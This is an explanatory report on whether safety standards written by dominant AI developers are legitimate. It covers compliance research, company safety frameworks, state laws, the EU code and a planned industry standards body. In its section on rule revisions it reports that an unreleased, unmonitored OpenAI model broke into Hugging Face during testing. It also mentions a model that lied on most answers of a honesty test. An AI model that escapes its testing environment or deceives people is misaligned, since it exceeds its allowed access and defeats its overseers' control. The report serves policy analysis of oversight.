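# Legitimacy of safety rules written by the dominant AI developers

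## What makes a rule legitimate, and why those who did not write it comply

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies that build the most capable AI models, plan to set up a private body to write safety standards for such models. They hope to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The standards are expected to cover testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. How the body would enforce them remains open.

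Most other AI companies would have no hand in drafting the standards, but they may have to meet them if large customers, insurers or governments begin to ask for proof of compliance. This raises the questions of whether those companies will do what the standards require and whether their competitors have any right to set rules for them. Both questions also arise outside AI. Stockbrokers, nuclear plant operators, banks and entire states have lived under rules that stronger parties drafted, and they have left a much longer record of who obeyed and why.

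A *frontier developer* is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A *rule-writer* drafts a rule. A *rule-taker* is a party that others expect to follow the rule, though it had little or no part in drafting it.

A *safety standard* is a written specification of how to make, test or run something so that it does acceptably little harm. For an AI model, it might set how long testers must spend trying to get dangerous help out of the model and what their report must contain. A law, which a legislature passes or an agency issues under powers from the legislature, binds everyone in the jurisdiction whether they agree to it or not. A standard is not binding by itself, and the people who make it binding often did not write it. A customer may include it in a contract, a *gatekeeper* (a party that can shut others out of a market or network) may make it a condition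 of entry, or a legislature may copy it into a statute.

### The right to rule and the belief in it

"Legitimate" has two meanings, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) separates them. An institution has *normative legitimacy* when it has the right to rule, which includes issuing rules and penalizing breach or rewarding compliance. Whether it has that right is a matter for moral argument. An institution has *perceived legitimacy*, the sociological sense of the word, when people widely believe that it has the right to rule. Whether they believe this is a matter of fact. The sociologist Mark Suchman described perceived legitimacy in 1995 as a general perception that an entity's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms and beliefs of some society, a definition that *Legitimacy and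 Authority in International Politics* (Hurd, 1999) quotes with approval.

Having the right to rule is different from being believed to have it. A group of well-liked companies might enjoy everyone's trust without having the right to rule anybody, while a careful and fair body might have that right and meet only suspicion. Buchanan and Keohane point out that people who disagree about whether the World Trade Organization (WTO) is legitimate are disagreeing about whether it has the right to rule, not about what people believe.

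Buchanan and Keohane judge a global institution's right to make rules by three criteria. It should not persist in serious injustice, it should bring benefits that no feasible alternative would greatly exceed, and its conduct should roughly match its own procedures and declared goals. The more fully an institution meets these criteria, the stronger its claim. Buchanan and Keohane deliberately require less than full justice, because people who disagree about justice still need institutions they can all support. Outsiders often cannot check any of the three criteria, so they also want institutions to release the information critics need and to let those critics contest the terms of the institution's accountability. Their example of a failure is the World Bank, which has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donor countries. A standards body that answered only to its founders would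 have the same defect.

Buchanan and Keohane argue that a weak party can consent to a rule and still have grounds to complain about it. A small democratic state cannot stay out of the WTO without seriously harming itself, so its signature is hardly voluntary. The same is true of a small AI company that signs a standard because it would otherwise lose its customers.

### Three reasons for obeying

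Perceived legitimacy is only one reason for following a rule. Hurd, asking why states obey international rules when no world government enforces them, distinguishes three: fear of punishment (coercion), a calculation that obeying is beneficial (self-interest), and a belief that the rule or its author ought to be obeyed (legitimacy).

Pellam is a hypothetical company whose AI models are somewhat behind the best. A group of larger companies has written a rule that requires developers to spend four weeks testing whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, and to publish the results, before releasing it. Pellam had no part in drafting the rule, which delays each of its releases by a month.

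Suppose first that Pellam tests out of fear, because a regulator has taken over the rule and can fine the company or block a release. Pellam does its four weeks of testing and resents them. Then the regulator loses its inspectors to a budget cut. At the next release Pellam tests for only four days, and its published report looks much as it did before. Hurd expects any system that rests on coercion to require heavy spending on surveillance and to get low compliance whenever the enforcer is not looking.

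Without a regulator, Pellam might still follow the rule for commercial reasons, but on Hurd's account this kind of loyalty lasts only as long as the benefits do. If hospitals and banks buy only from developers that publish the test results, and their contracts are worth more than the lost month, Pellam tests willingly and advertises that it does. When a cheaper rival wins the same customers two years later without any tests, Pellam recalculates and stops testing.

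In the third version, Pellam's managers think the group had the right to set the rule, perhaps because it heard all sides and obeys the rule itself. Pellam keeps the four weeks of testing in its release schedule even after the inspectors leave and customers lose interest. An engineer who wants to skip the test now has to justify skipping it. Hurd calls this internalisation, meaning that the rule has become part of how the company understands its own interests. But Pellam may also lose this reason for testing overnight if it learns that the group has been releasing untested models, even though the fines and contracts haven't changed. And a company that thinks a rule-writer has no right to rule may refuse on principle, even when complying would be in its interest.

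The first two motives, coercion and self-interest, can be hard to tell apart when the parties are companies. Hurd ties coercion to physical force, which is remote from most dealings between software firms. Another of his tests suits companies better. Coercion leaves a party worse off than it was before, whereas a self-interested party takes the best option available, even if someone else has removed the others. It is hard to say which motive applies when a cloud provider starts to bar untested models from its servers.

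Rule-writers have good reason to want others to believe their rules are legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that moral commitment can sustain support for an institution after interests have shifted and threats have lost their credibility. This is a conjecture about psychology, and experimenters have directly tested similar ideas. Hurd adds that coercion causes resentment, which makes people less likely to comply willingly the next time. He also thinks that most social structures begin in force or self-interest and that some of them acquire legitimacy later.

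From outside, the three Pellams look identical until something changes. Hurd insists that even a high compliance rate cannot reveal a motive. An observer can instead collect the reasons rule-takers give for complying, study their excuses when they do not, or watch whether other powerful parties defend a threatened institution. Hurd concedes that none of these methods is conclusive, and that public statements are the least conclusive because speakers shade them to look virtuous or hard-headed. The best evidence comes when a threat or reward disappears and compliance either stops or continues. Even then, compliance may continue out of habit, and Thomas (2013) distinguishes legitimacy from habit as well as from coercion and self-interest. If a test stayed in Pellam's schedule through inertia, it would look like conviction for a year or two.

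### Participation, procedure and results

Scholars of the European Union have argued since at least the early 1990s about what could lead people to accept a rule-writer as legitimate, because the Union makes rules for people who do not directly elect its government. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf supplied the basic distinction between input-oriented arguments for legitimacy, which appeal to people's part in making the rules, and output-oriented arguments, which appeal to how well the rules solve problems (Scharpf 2003, *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*). Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, matches the pair to Abraham Lincoln's government "by the people" and "for the people", and adds a third source, throughput, which is the quality of the process by which officials and interest groups turn demands into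 rules.

The sources of legitimacy are participation, procedure and results. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, judge procedure by its accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. These criteria can conflict. For example, a body may be strictly accountable to its overseers but hear from very few of the people it affects.

Participation and results can partly make up for each other. People tolerate a rule-writer they did not choose if the rules work, and they tolerate mediocre rules if they had a real say in them. Schmidt argues that procedure works differently. Good procedure is unlikely to make people accept a bad policy or their lack of a say in it, but biased, corrupt or incompetent procedure discredits the whole arrangement, even when the results are good and participation is wide.

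A rule-writer that relies on good results for its legitimacy is vulnerable when results turn bad. *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap* (2014) reports that average trust in the European Union fell from 57 to 33 percent between September 2007 and the end of 2012, and connects the fall with the euro crisis. Trust is not quite the same as belief in a right to rule, but a drop of that size in five years suggests that the EU had little legitimacy that didn't depend on results.

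This problem is harder for writers of AI safety standards. The harms that matter most to them are rare or have not happened yet, so they can seldom point to a record of disasters avoided. If they also keep the drafting to themselves, the legitimacy of their standards has to depend mostly on procedure. Schmidt and Wood consider procedure indispensable in such conditions, when participation is remote and results are indeterminate in the short term, but they insist that it can never be enough alone.

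### Signing and complying

Counting signatures is a poor way to judge a rule's success, though it is the easiest. *Adoption* means signing, joining or enacting a rule. *Compliance* means behaving as the rule requires. *Paper compliance* is formal adoption with little change in behaviour. If Pellam signs the testing rule, posts a policy on its website and then runs the test for only an afternoon on last year's model, it has complied only on paper. A company may also refuse to sign but still run the test for the full four weeks.

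The public can see whether a company has adopted a rule, but usually not whether it complies. Checking whether Pellam complied requires access to its test logs and the skill to read them. Pellam controls the logs and employs many of the people who have that skill. Loose wording makes compliance even harder to check, because almost any amount of testing satisfies a rule that calls for "appropriate" testing.

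### When high compliance means little

A compliance rate can mislead even when it is measured well and reported honestly. By the mid-1990s a number of scholars, including the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, had reported that states generally keep their treaties with little enforcement. They attributed breaches mostly to ambiguous wording, lack of capacity or economic upheaval, and argued that advice and assistance remedy them better than punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but disputed the inference that enforcement matters little.

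They give the example of a school board member who has cut her district's music budget. To find out whether the cuts did harm, she counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her district and at fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The counts are about the same, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, without considering that her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break, so high compliance may partly reflect which treaties they chose.

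The school board member lacked a measure of difficulty. For treaties, Downs and colleagues call this measure depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Many treaties with good compliance records are shallow. SALT II, an arms control agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but most of the cuts in their emissions came before it was ratified.

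In a simple model used by Downs and colleagues, deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Two countries each charge a 100 percent tariff, and each would gain by cheating on a mutual reduction while the other kept its word. Only the prospect that the other side will suspend the deal deters cheating. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal, so the suspension has to last longer. A 5 percent cut needs a suspension of two periods, and even permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. This limit exists because future losses weigh less than present gains. Downs and colleagues assume that each period counts for 95 percent of the one before, so losing the deal's benefits permanently weighs only nineteen times as much as losing them for one period immediately. No suspension can deter cheating that gains more than that.

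The historical evidence is more mixed. Trade rules and European integration fit the argument well, since enforcement grew stronger as the commitments deepened. So does the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, a very ambitious arms agreement that states repeatedly and deliberately violated. But some later treaties made large cuts to missiles and conventional forces without providing for enforcement. Downs and colleagues concede that these look like exceptions, but question how deep the commitments really were, since the Soviet system they restrained was about to disappear. Their measure of depth also depends on a guess about what states would have done without a treaty, and they call their own estimates crude.

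The *selection problem* is that those who sign up to a rule may be those who would have behaved that way anyway. This can happen because only the careful sign up, or because the drafters require only what they already do. Scharpf describes something close to the second case in the European Union, which has generally avoided legitimacy problems because the policies it can adopt rest on broad agreement among governments. If AI developers wrote their existing practice into a standard, they would comply with it almost perfectly from the first day. Compliance is informative when it comes from developers that did not write the standard and find it burdensome to follow.

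### Five questions for each case

Rules for stockbrokers, reactors and defeated states have little in common on the surface. The same five questions make them comparable.

1. Who wrote the rules? The answer covers the formal authors and anyone whose agreement they could not do without.
2. Who had to follow the rules without a part in writing them? These are the parties whose compliance needs explaining, since the authors could have chosen rules that suited themselves.
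3. What rewarded compliance or punished breach? Where the rewards and penalties are large, belief in the rule-writer may have little left to explain. Where they lapse, it becomes possible to see whether belief was there.
4. How did anyone measure compliance, and who did the measuring? A count of signatories, a company's own report and a surprise inspection are evidence of very different quality.
5. What happened to those who objected? Some objectors win amendments, some leave and pay a price for it, and some stay and comply on paper. A rule-writer that has never lost an argument with a rule-taker may have written excellent rules, or may have left nobody in a position to argue.

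## Safety frameworks written by AI companies, and how they became pledges and laws

In September 2023 Anthropic published the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a set of rules it had written for itself. It was the first *safety framework*, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The research organisation METR had introduced the idea that year, and it recounts the history in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its *Frontier Safety Framework* in the first half of 2024. By the end of 2025, seventeen other companies had promised to write similar policies, and California had passed a law requiring large developers to write one.

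### One threshold and its safeguard

A safety framework consists mostly of conditional promises. The developer names a capability that would make a model dangerous and tests its models for it. If a model has the capability, the developer promises to put certain safeguards in place before going further.

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. To judge how close a model is, Anthropic has measured how much the model helps novices and how well it can automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began requiring an argument that the model is far enough from the threshold, reasoning that preset tests may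 miss new risks or be stricter than necessary.

The matching safeguards are called ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says they include classifiers, which are filters that screen conversations for dangerous content, and exemptions from the filters for trusted users. The company also looks for jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), partly by offering bounties to people who find them. Other measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because anyone who stole them could run the model without any filter.

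Anthropic's threshold depends heavily on the word "significantly", which the company does not quantify. OpenAI's corresponding threshold is whether a model gives novices meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 provided, and Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with that in a world without generative AI. The three companies are trying to measure roughly the same thing, but each chose its own baseline. Frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk used in aviation and nuclear power, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

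### Who kept the White House promises

In July 2023, shortly before the first framework appeared, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary White House commitments, which were looser than the frameworks. They covered matters such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on what models can and cannot do. Eight more companies signed in September, including IBM, Nvidia and Cohere, and Apple signed in July 2024. Because these later companies joined a text that others had already accepted, their record is an early test of whether such rules work beyond the first companies to sign.

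Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insiders who might steal its model weights. They then looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored each company on every indicator, agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

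The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent and Apple last with 13.3 percent. The July signatories averaged 69.0 percent, compared with 44.6 percent for the September signatories.

A two-month head start can hardly explain so wide a gap, since both groups had more than fifteen months before the scoring. Signing early also seems to matter little in itself. Six of the seven July signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier developers, and they averaged 74.4 percent. Inflection, the only July signatory outside the Forum, scored 36.7 percent, below the September average. The July group's lead therefore comes entirely from Forum members, although one company outside the Forum is slim evidence about the effect of signing early.

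The Forum may have helped its members to comply. It publishes technical reports partly for that purpose. But membership also has a selection problem, because the companies that join an association for frontier safety are likely to be those that already do most of the work. Wealth explains the ranking less well. Apple and Nvidia, two of the most valuable companies in the world, scored 13.3 and 50.0 percent, while the much smaller Anthropic scored 80.0. (Apple did have only five months between signing and scoring.)

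Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments better suited the July signatories' business, and several details support this. The July text applied to models more powerful than the current frontier, which it defined by GPT-4, Claude 2 and other products of the July signatories. When the September companies joined, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but some signatories largely do not develop models and so have few weights to protect. A poor fit could also raise a score, since companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for watermarking.

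The study also measures what companies publish more directly than what they do. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, so a company could fulfil the others in private and still score zero. The scores also don't show how much even the leading companies would have done without signing. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which is close to advertising, but none met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology, which brings little commercial reward.

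### Who kept the Seoul promise

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international AI summit in Seoul, and four joined later. The commitments drew on the three original frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes. The signatories promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, to explain what they would do if a model reached them, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not bring its risks back below them. They also promised to publish a framework covering these points by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025).

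Twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two were IBM, which had summarised its existing practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

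Twelve of the twenty companies that signed the pledge published a framework, but that count overstates the pledge's effect, because three of the twelve had written the template and had nothing left to do. Of the other seventeen companies, nine published a framework. According to METR's comparison, three of those nine, from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia, contain no capability thresholds. A company might define an intolerable risk in some other way, but thresholds are the central part of the design the companies had signed up to, and only six of the seventeen included them.

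Nationality explains only a little of this. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a safety framework. But Inflection in the United States and Mistral in France had not published one either, while Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Cohere in Canada had. The pledge carried no penalty for missing the deadline.

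Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve published safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The criteria are demanding for a young field. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, which means much of the shortfall is in measures that at least one rival has already promised to take.

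Some companies that adopted rules written by the leading developers promised more than those developers did. G42 committed to annual external audits of its compliance with its framework, and it scored 38 percent on governance, compared with 12 percent for Google DeepMind. Other developers might learn from G42. Stelling and colleagues also offer a less flattering explanation, that companies behind the frontier face less pressure to carry out their commitments and so can make more ambitious ones.

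xAI, the developer of the Grok models, shows how a latecomer can treat even a clear rule of its own. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes the findings of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks such policies. In August 2025, six months after the Seoul deadline, xAI published a full framework with an unusually definite threshold: it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI's justification was that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

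The most recent broad comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, and seven outside experts used it to grade them. The grades appear here alongside the institute's findings on the Seoul pledge and the European Union's code of practice.

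| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Seoul pledge | Published framework | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Signed | Yes | Signed |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Signed | Yes | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Signed | Yes | Signed |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | Signed | Yes | Declined |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D- (0.88) | Signed | No | No public stance |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | Not signed | No | No public stance |
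| xAI | F (0.65) | Signed | Yes | Safety chapter only |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | Not signed | No | No public stance |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Signed | No | Signed |

Excluding the three companies that wrote the template, a signature is a weak guide to a company's grade in a group this small. Mistral signed both the Seoul pledge and the code and came last. Alibaba Cloud signed neither but did better than xAI, which signed the pledge and part of the code.

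The index has weaknesses as a measure of compliance. The institute cannot check what companies report about themselves, and each expert decided how to weigh the indicators. One indicator is whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire. A ranking based on criteria close to the original frameworks will also tend to favour the companies that wrote them, much as the White House indicators did. Still, those companies received mediocre grades, so the reviewers did not treat the companies' practice as the standard of adequacy.

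### How the authors loosened their own rules

A company that writes its own safety framework can also change it without anyone else's agreement, as OpenAI did in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would release no model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a high-risk model after taking steps to reduce the danger. OpenAI also removed persuasion, such as the use of models in political campaigns, from the framework and left it to other policies.

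The same revision, described in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "more protective". Fortune summarized this as OpenAI possibly releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had released a similar one, which leaves out most of these conditions.

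Google DeepMind made a comparable change between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework. The newer version lets the company justify releasing a model by how little risk it adds compared with competitors' models. It is also vaguer about what counts as a dangerous acceleration of AI research. Version 2.0 gave the example of doubling the 2020 to 2024 pace, while version 3.0 mentions only a substantial acceleration from historical rates. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes or similar ones at xAI, which replaced "would" with "may" in several promises and dropped a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards. They caution that a company can weaken its public wording without weakening its practice.

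Anthropic, which started the practice of writing these frameworks, also made the largest retreat. Under its old policy, it had promised to pause development if it could not keep a model's risks acceptable, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic cited a collective action problem, arguing that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation had not yet arisen.

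The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The ASL-3 safeguards remain part of the company's own plan. Anthropic now firmly promises to delay its most capable models only when it has a clear lead, or when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can show that its own risks are contained. If a careless rival is close behind, which is when a promise to pause would hurt Anthropic most, it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

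Gallagher quotes a further reason from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. Karnofsky said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that a model lacked a dangerous capability, since the opposite finding could stop the business. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict rule can bias the measurement it depends on whenever the company bound by the rule does the measuring.

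Critics disagreed about how much credit Anthropic deserved for being open about its retreat. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thought officially breaking a commitment was better than silently breaking it later. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause.

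A clause that lets a developer drop a safeguard if its rivals drop theirs may be more than an excuse, because the threat could deter rivals from doing so. In the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, each country similarly keeps its word because the other would otherwise suspend the deal. But suspending a tariff deal hurts the country that cheated. If Google DeepMind relaxed a safeguard because a competitor had released an unprotected model, the competitor would lose at most a commercial advantage, and the public would bear most of the added risk. Stelling and colleagues describe how lower standards could spread, since each company measures itself against the others and one that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline for the rest. But they also report the Frontier Model Forum's concern that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage.

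Some revisions have made the rules stricter. In August 2026 OpenAI announced another rewrite of its framework, after an unreleased model broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing and another, Astra, came close to the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring in the training of its most capable models, which uses about a fifth more computing power, and it paused some training for about two weeks. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning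 (training by trial and reward). OpenAI took these steps because its own models had alarmed it, not in response to a rule-taker's complaint or a regulator's order.

### State laws built on company documents

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, made safety frameworks a legal requirement for large frontier developers, where they had been a voluntary commitment. Each developer must write, publish and comply with a framework, and the state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. The law lists subjects the framework must cover, including how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk, but it lets the developer choose those thresholds.

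New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) credits California's SB 53 with inspiring the frameworks in both states. The laws also require developers to report serious incidents, on terms the legislators set themselves. California allows fifteen days and New York seventy-two hours, but both require a report within a day if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

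Singer and colleagues defend the Californian design on the grounds that companies hold most of the technical knowledge and a legislature that fixed detailed rules now might choose the wrong ones. The state therefore lets developers design their own precautions, collects the evidence and gives public bodies power to verify it. The argument is reasonable, though two contributors to the report have since gone to work for Anthropic and OpenAI. Its weak point is that the law holds companies to promises they wrote themselves, so it punishes a developer with a strict framework for conduct that would be legal for a developer with a vague one.

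An early test of the arrangement was a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI had classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring, for any model with that classification, safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

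OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to a model that could also act autonomously over long periods. The company says it has no robust way to evaluate that ability. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another critic, found no ambiguity in the text. Gallagher alleges only that OpenAI breached its own framework, but SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their frameworks, so such a breach could also violate the statute. No independent body exists to settle such a dispute before the model goes on sale.

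Developers have also begun to keep separate legal and voluntary frameworks. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* for legal purposes. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. In May 2026, OpenAI similarly published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to address the legal requirements, while its *Preparedness Framework* continues to govern practices that go beyond them. OpenAI says it separates the two because the voluntary document may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the amounts of computing power that trigger the laws. But the separation also means a developer can keep its more ambitious promises in a document that it does not offer to the regulator as its legal framework.

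Even a proven violation would cost little. Gallagher compares the $1 million maximum penalty with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation. In Hurd's terms, this is weak coercion. If developers comply with SB 53, they probably have other reasons, such as their reputation or the ease of complying with rules they wrote themselves.

### The European code and its refusers

The European Union had independent experts draft its code of practice for general-purpose AI instead of leaving the drafting to each company. The code spells out how a developer can meet its duties under the EU's AI Act, which took effect for such models in August 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses still has the same duties and must find another way to show that it meets them.

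The experts kept the companies' template. Their second draft already required signatories to adopt a "Safety and Security Framework" and make it available to the EU's AI Office. But the code sets stricter requirements than SB 53 for what a framework must contain. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so promising to act when risks become "severe" is not enough.

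Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign. Meta remained in the market and subject to the Act, and its refusal does not seem to have made it less careful. It rose from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index and published a fuller safety framework. Mistral, which signed the whole code, still had no public framework. It may have sent one to the AI Office, since compliance with the code does not depend on publication, but outsiders cannot tell.

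The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties for such models since August 2026. Four months is too little time to learn whether signatories behave differently from Meta once fines are possible. The code already offers a cleaner test of legitimacy than the American laws, because the companies it binds did not write it. A developer that objects to a European requirement cannot avoid it by rewriting its own framework.

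Some developers would like to write more of the rules again. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that in September 2026, as governments looked into recent hacking incidents involving AI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued for safety standards led by industry and developed alongside government oversight. They said this could deal with cybersecurity risks without a "race to the bottom". Other bodies could also draft standards. A foundation drafted the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026, but a foundation cannot fine a developer or bar it from a market, so it has to rely on persuasion. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have more leverage, because the three companies share customers and suppliers with many smaller developers.

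## The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have tentatively named their planned body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The idea comes from an essay that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published on 14 July 2026. Hassabis wanted the industry to pay for a standards body and the US government to oversee it. By late September the companies were going ahead without the government.

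### From an essay to a private body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed that the United States create a body to test the most powerful AI models before their release. He based the idea on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA is a *self-regulatory organisation*, a body that an industry runs or funds to make and enforce rules for itself, sometimes under government supervision. Hassabis hoped to have the AI body working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

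Rivals quickly praised the proposal. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI*, lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the supporters. OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk both called the plan "thoughtful". Even David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar and usually an opponent of technology regulation, thought it better than having the government regulate frontier AI directly. The praise committed nobody to anything, since the plan's first stage was voluntary. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a tougher approach, in which a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation could block model releases from the start.

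For a few weeks the government seemed likely to take part. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported on 20 July that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet AI models with industry input. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and the SEC would have supervised the new body. Officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled before the end of the summer.

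Stan reports that the order failed because it did not win enough support inside the administration. 李's longer account of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use. The two explanations are compatible, since officials may have backed away because two such powerful executives objected. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more, so the companies were not defying the government when they went ahead alone.

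Representatives of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been meeting as a working group since July, according to the Chinese news agency 财联社's *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026). On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development and for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* notes that the talks began before the essay. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days after the essay appeared, and on 24 September The Information reported the plan for a body without government oversight.

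By then the working group was discussing who might run the body. The names included Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the Trump White House on AI until June; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, was a candidate for scientific adviser. So was Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the government's AI testing centre. The companies had not yet approached everyone on the list. Most of these people would bring authority from outside the three companies, though Christiano's board seat ties him to OpenAI.

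As of early December 2026, the companies do not appear to have launched the authority or published any standards. Most of what is known about its design comes from people close to the working group who spoke to reporters in September.

### How the standards would work

The body would first have to decide which models to cover. In Hassabis's version, a model counts as "frontier-class" if it scores above set thresholds on standard tests of ability, called benchmarks. The body would choose the benchmarks and update them regularly. It would treat American and foreign models alike, whether or not their developers publish the parameters. It would exempt any model below the thresholds. The Standards Authority would also write benchmarks to decide which models need assessment.

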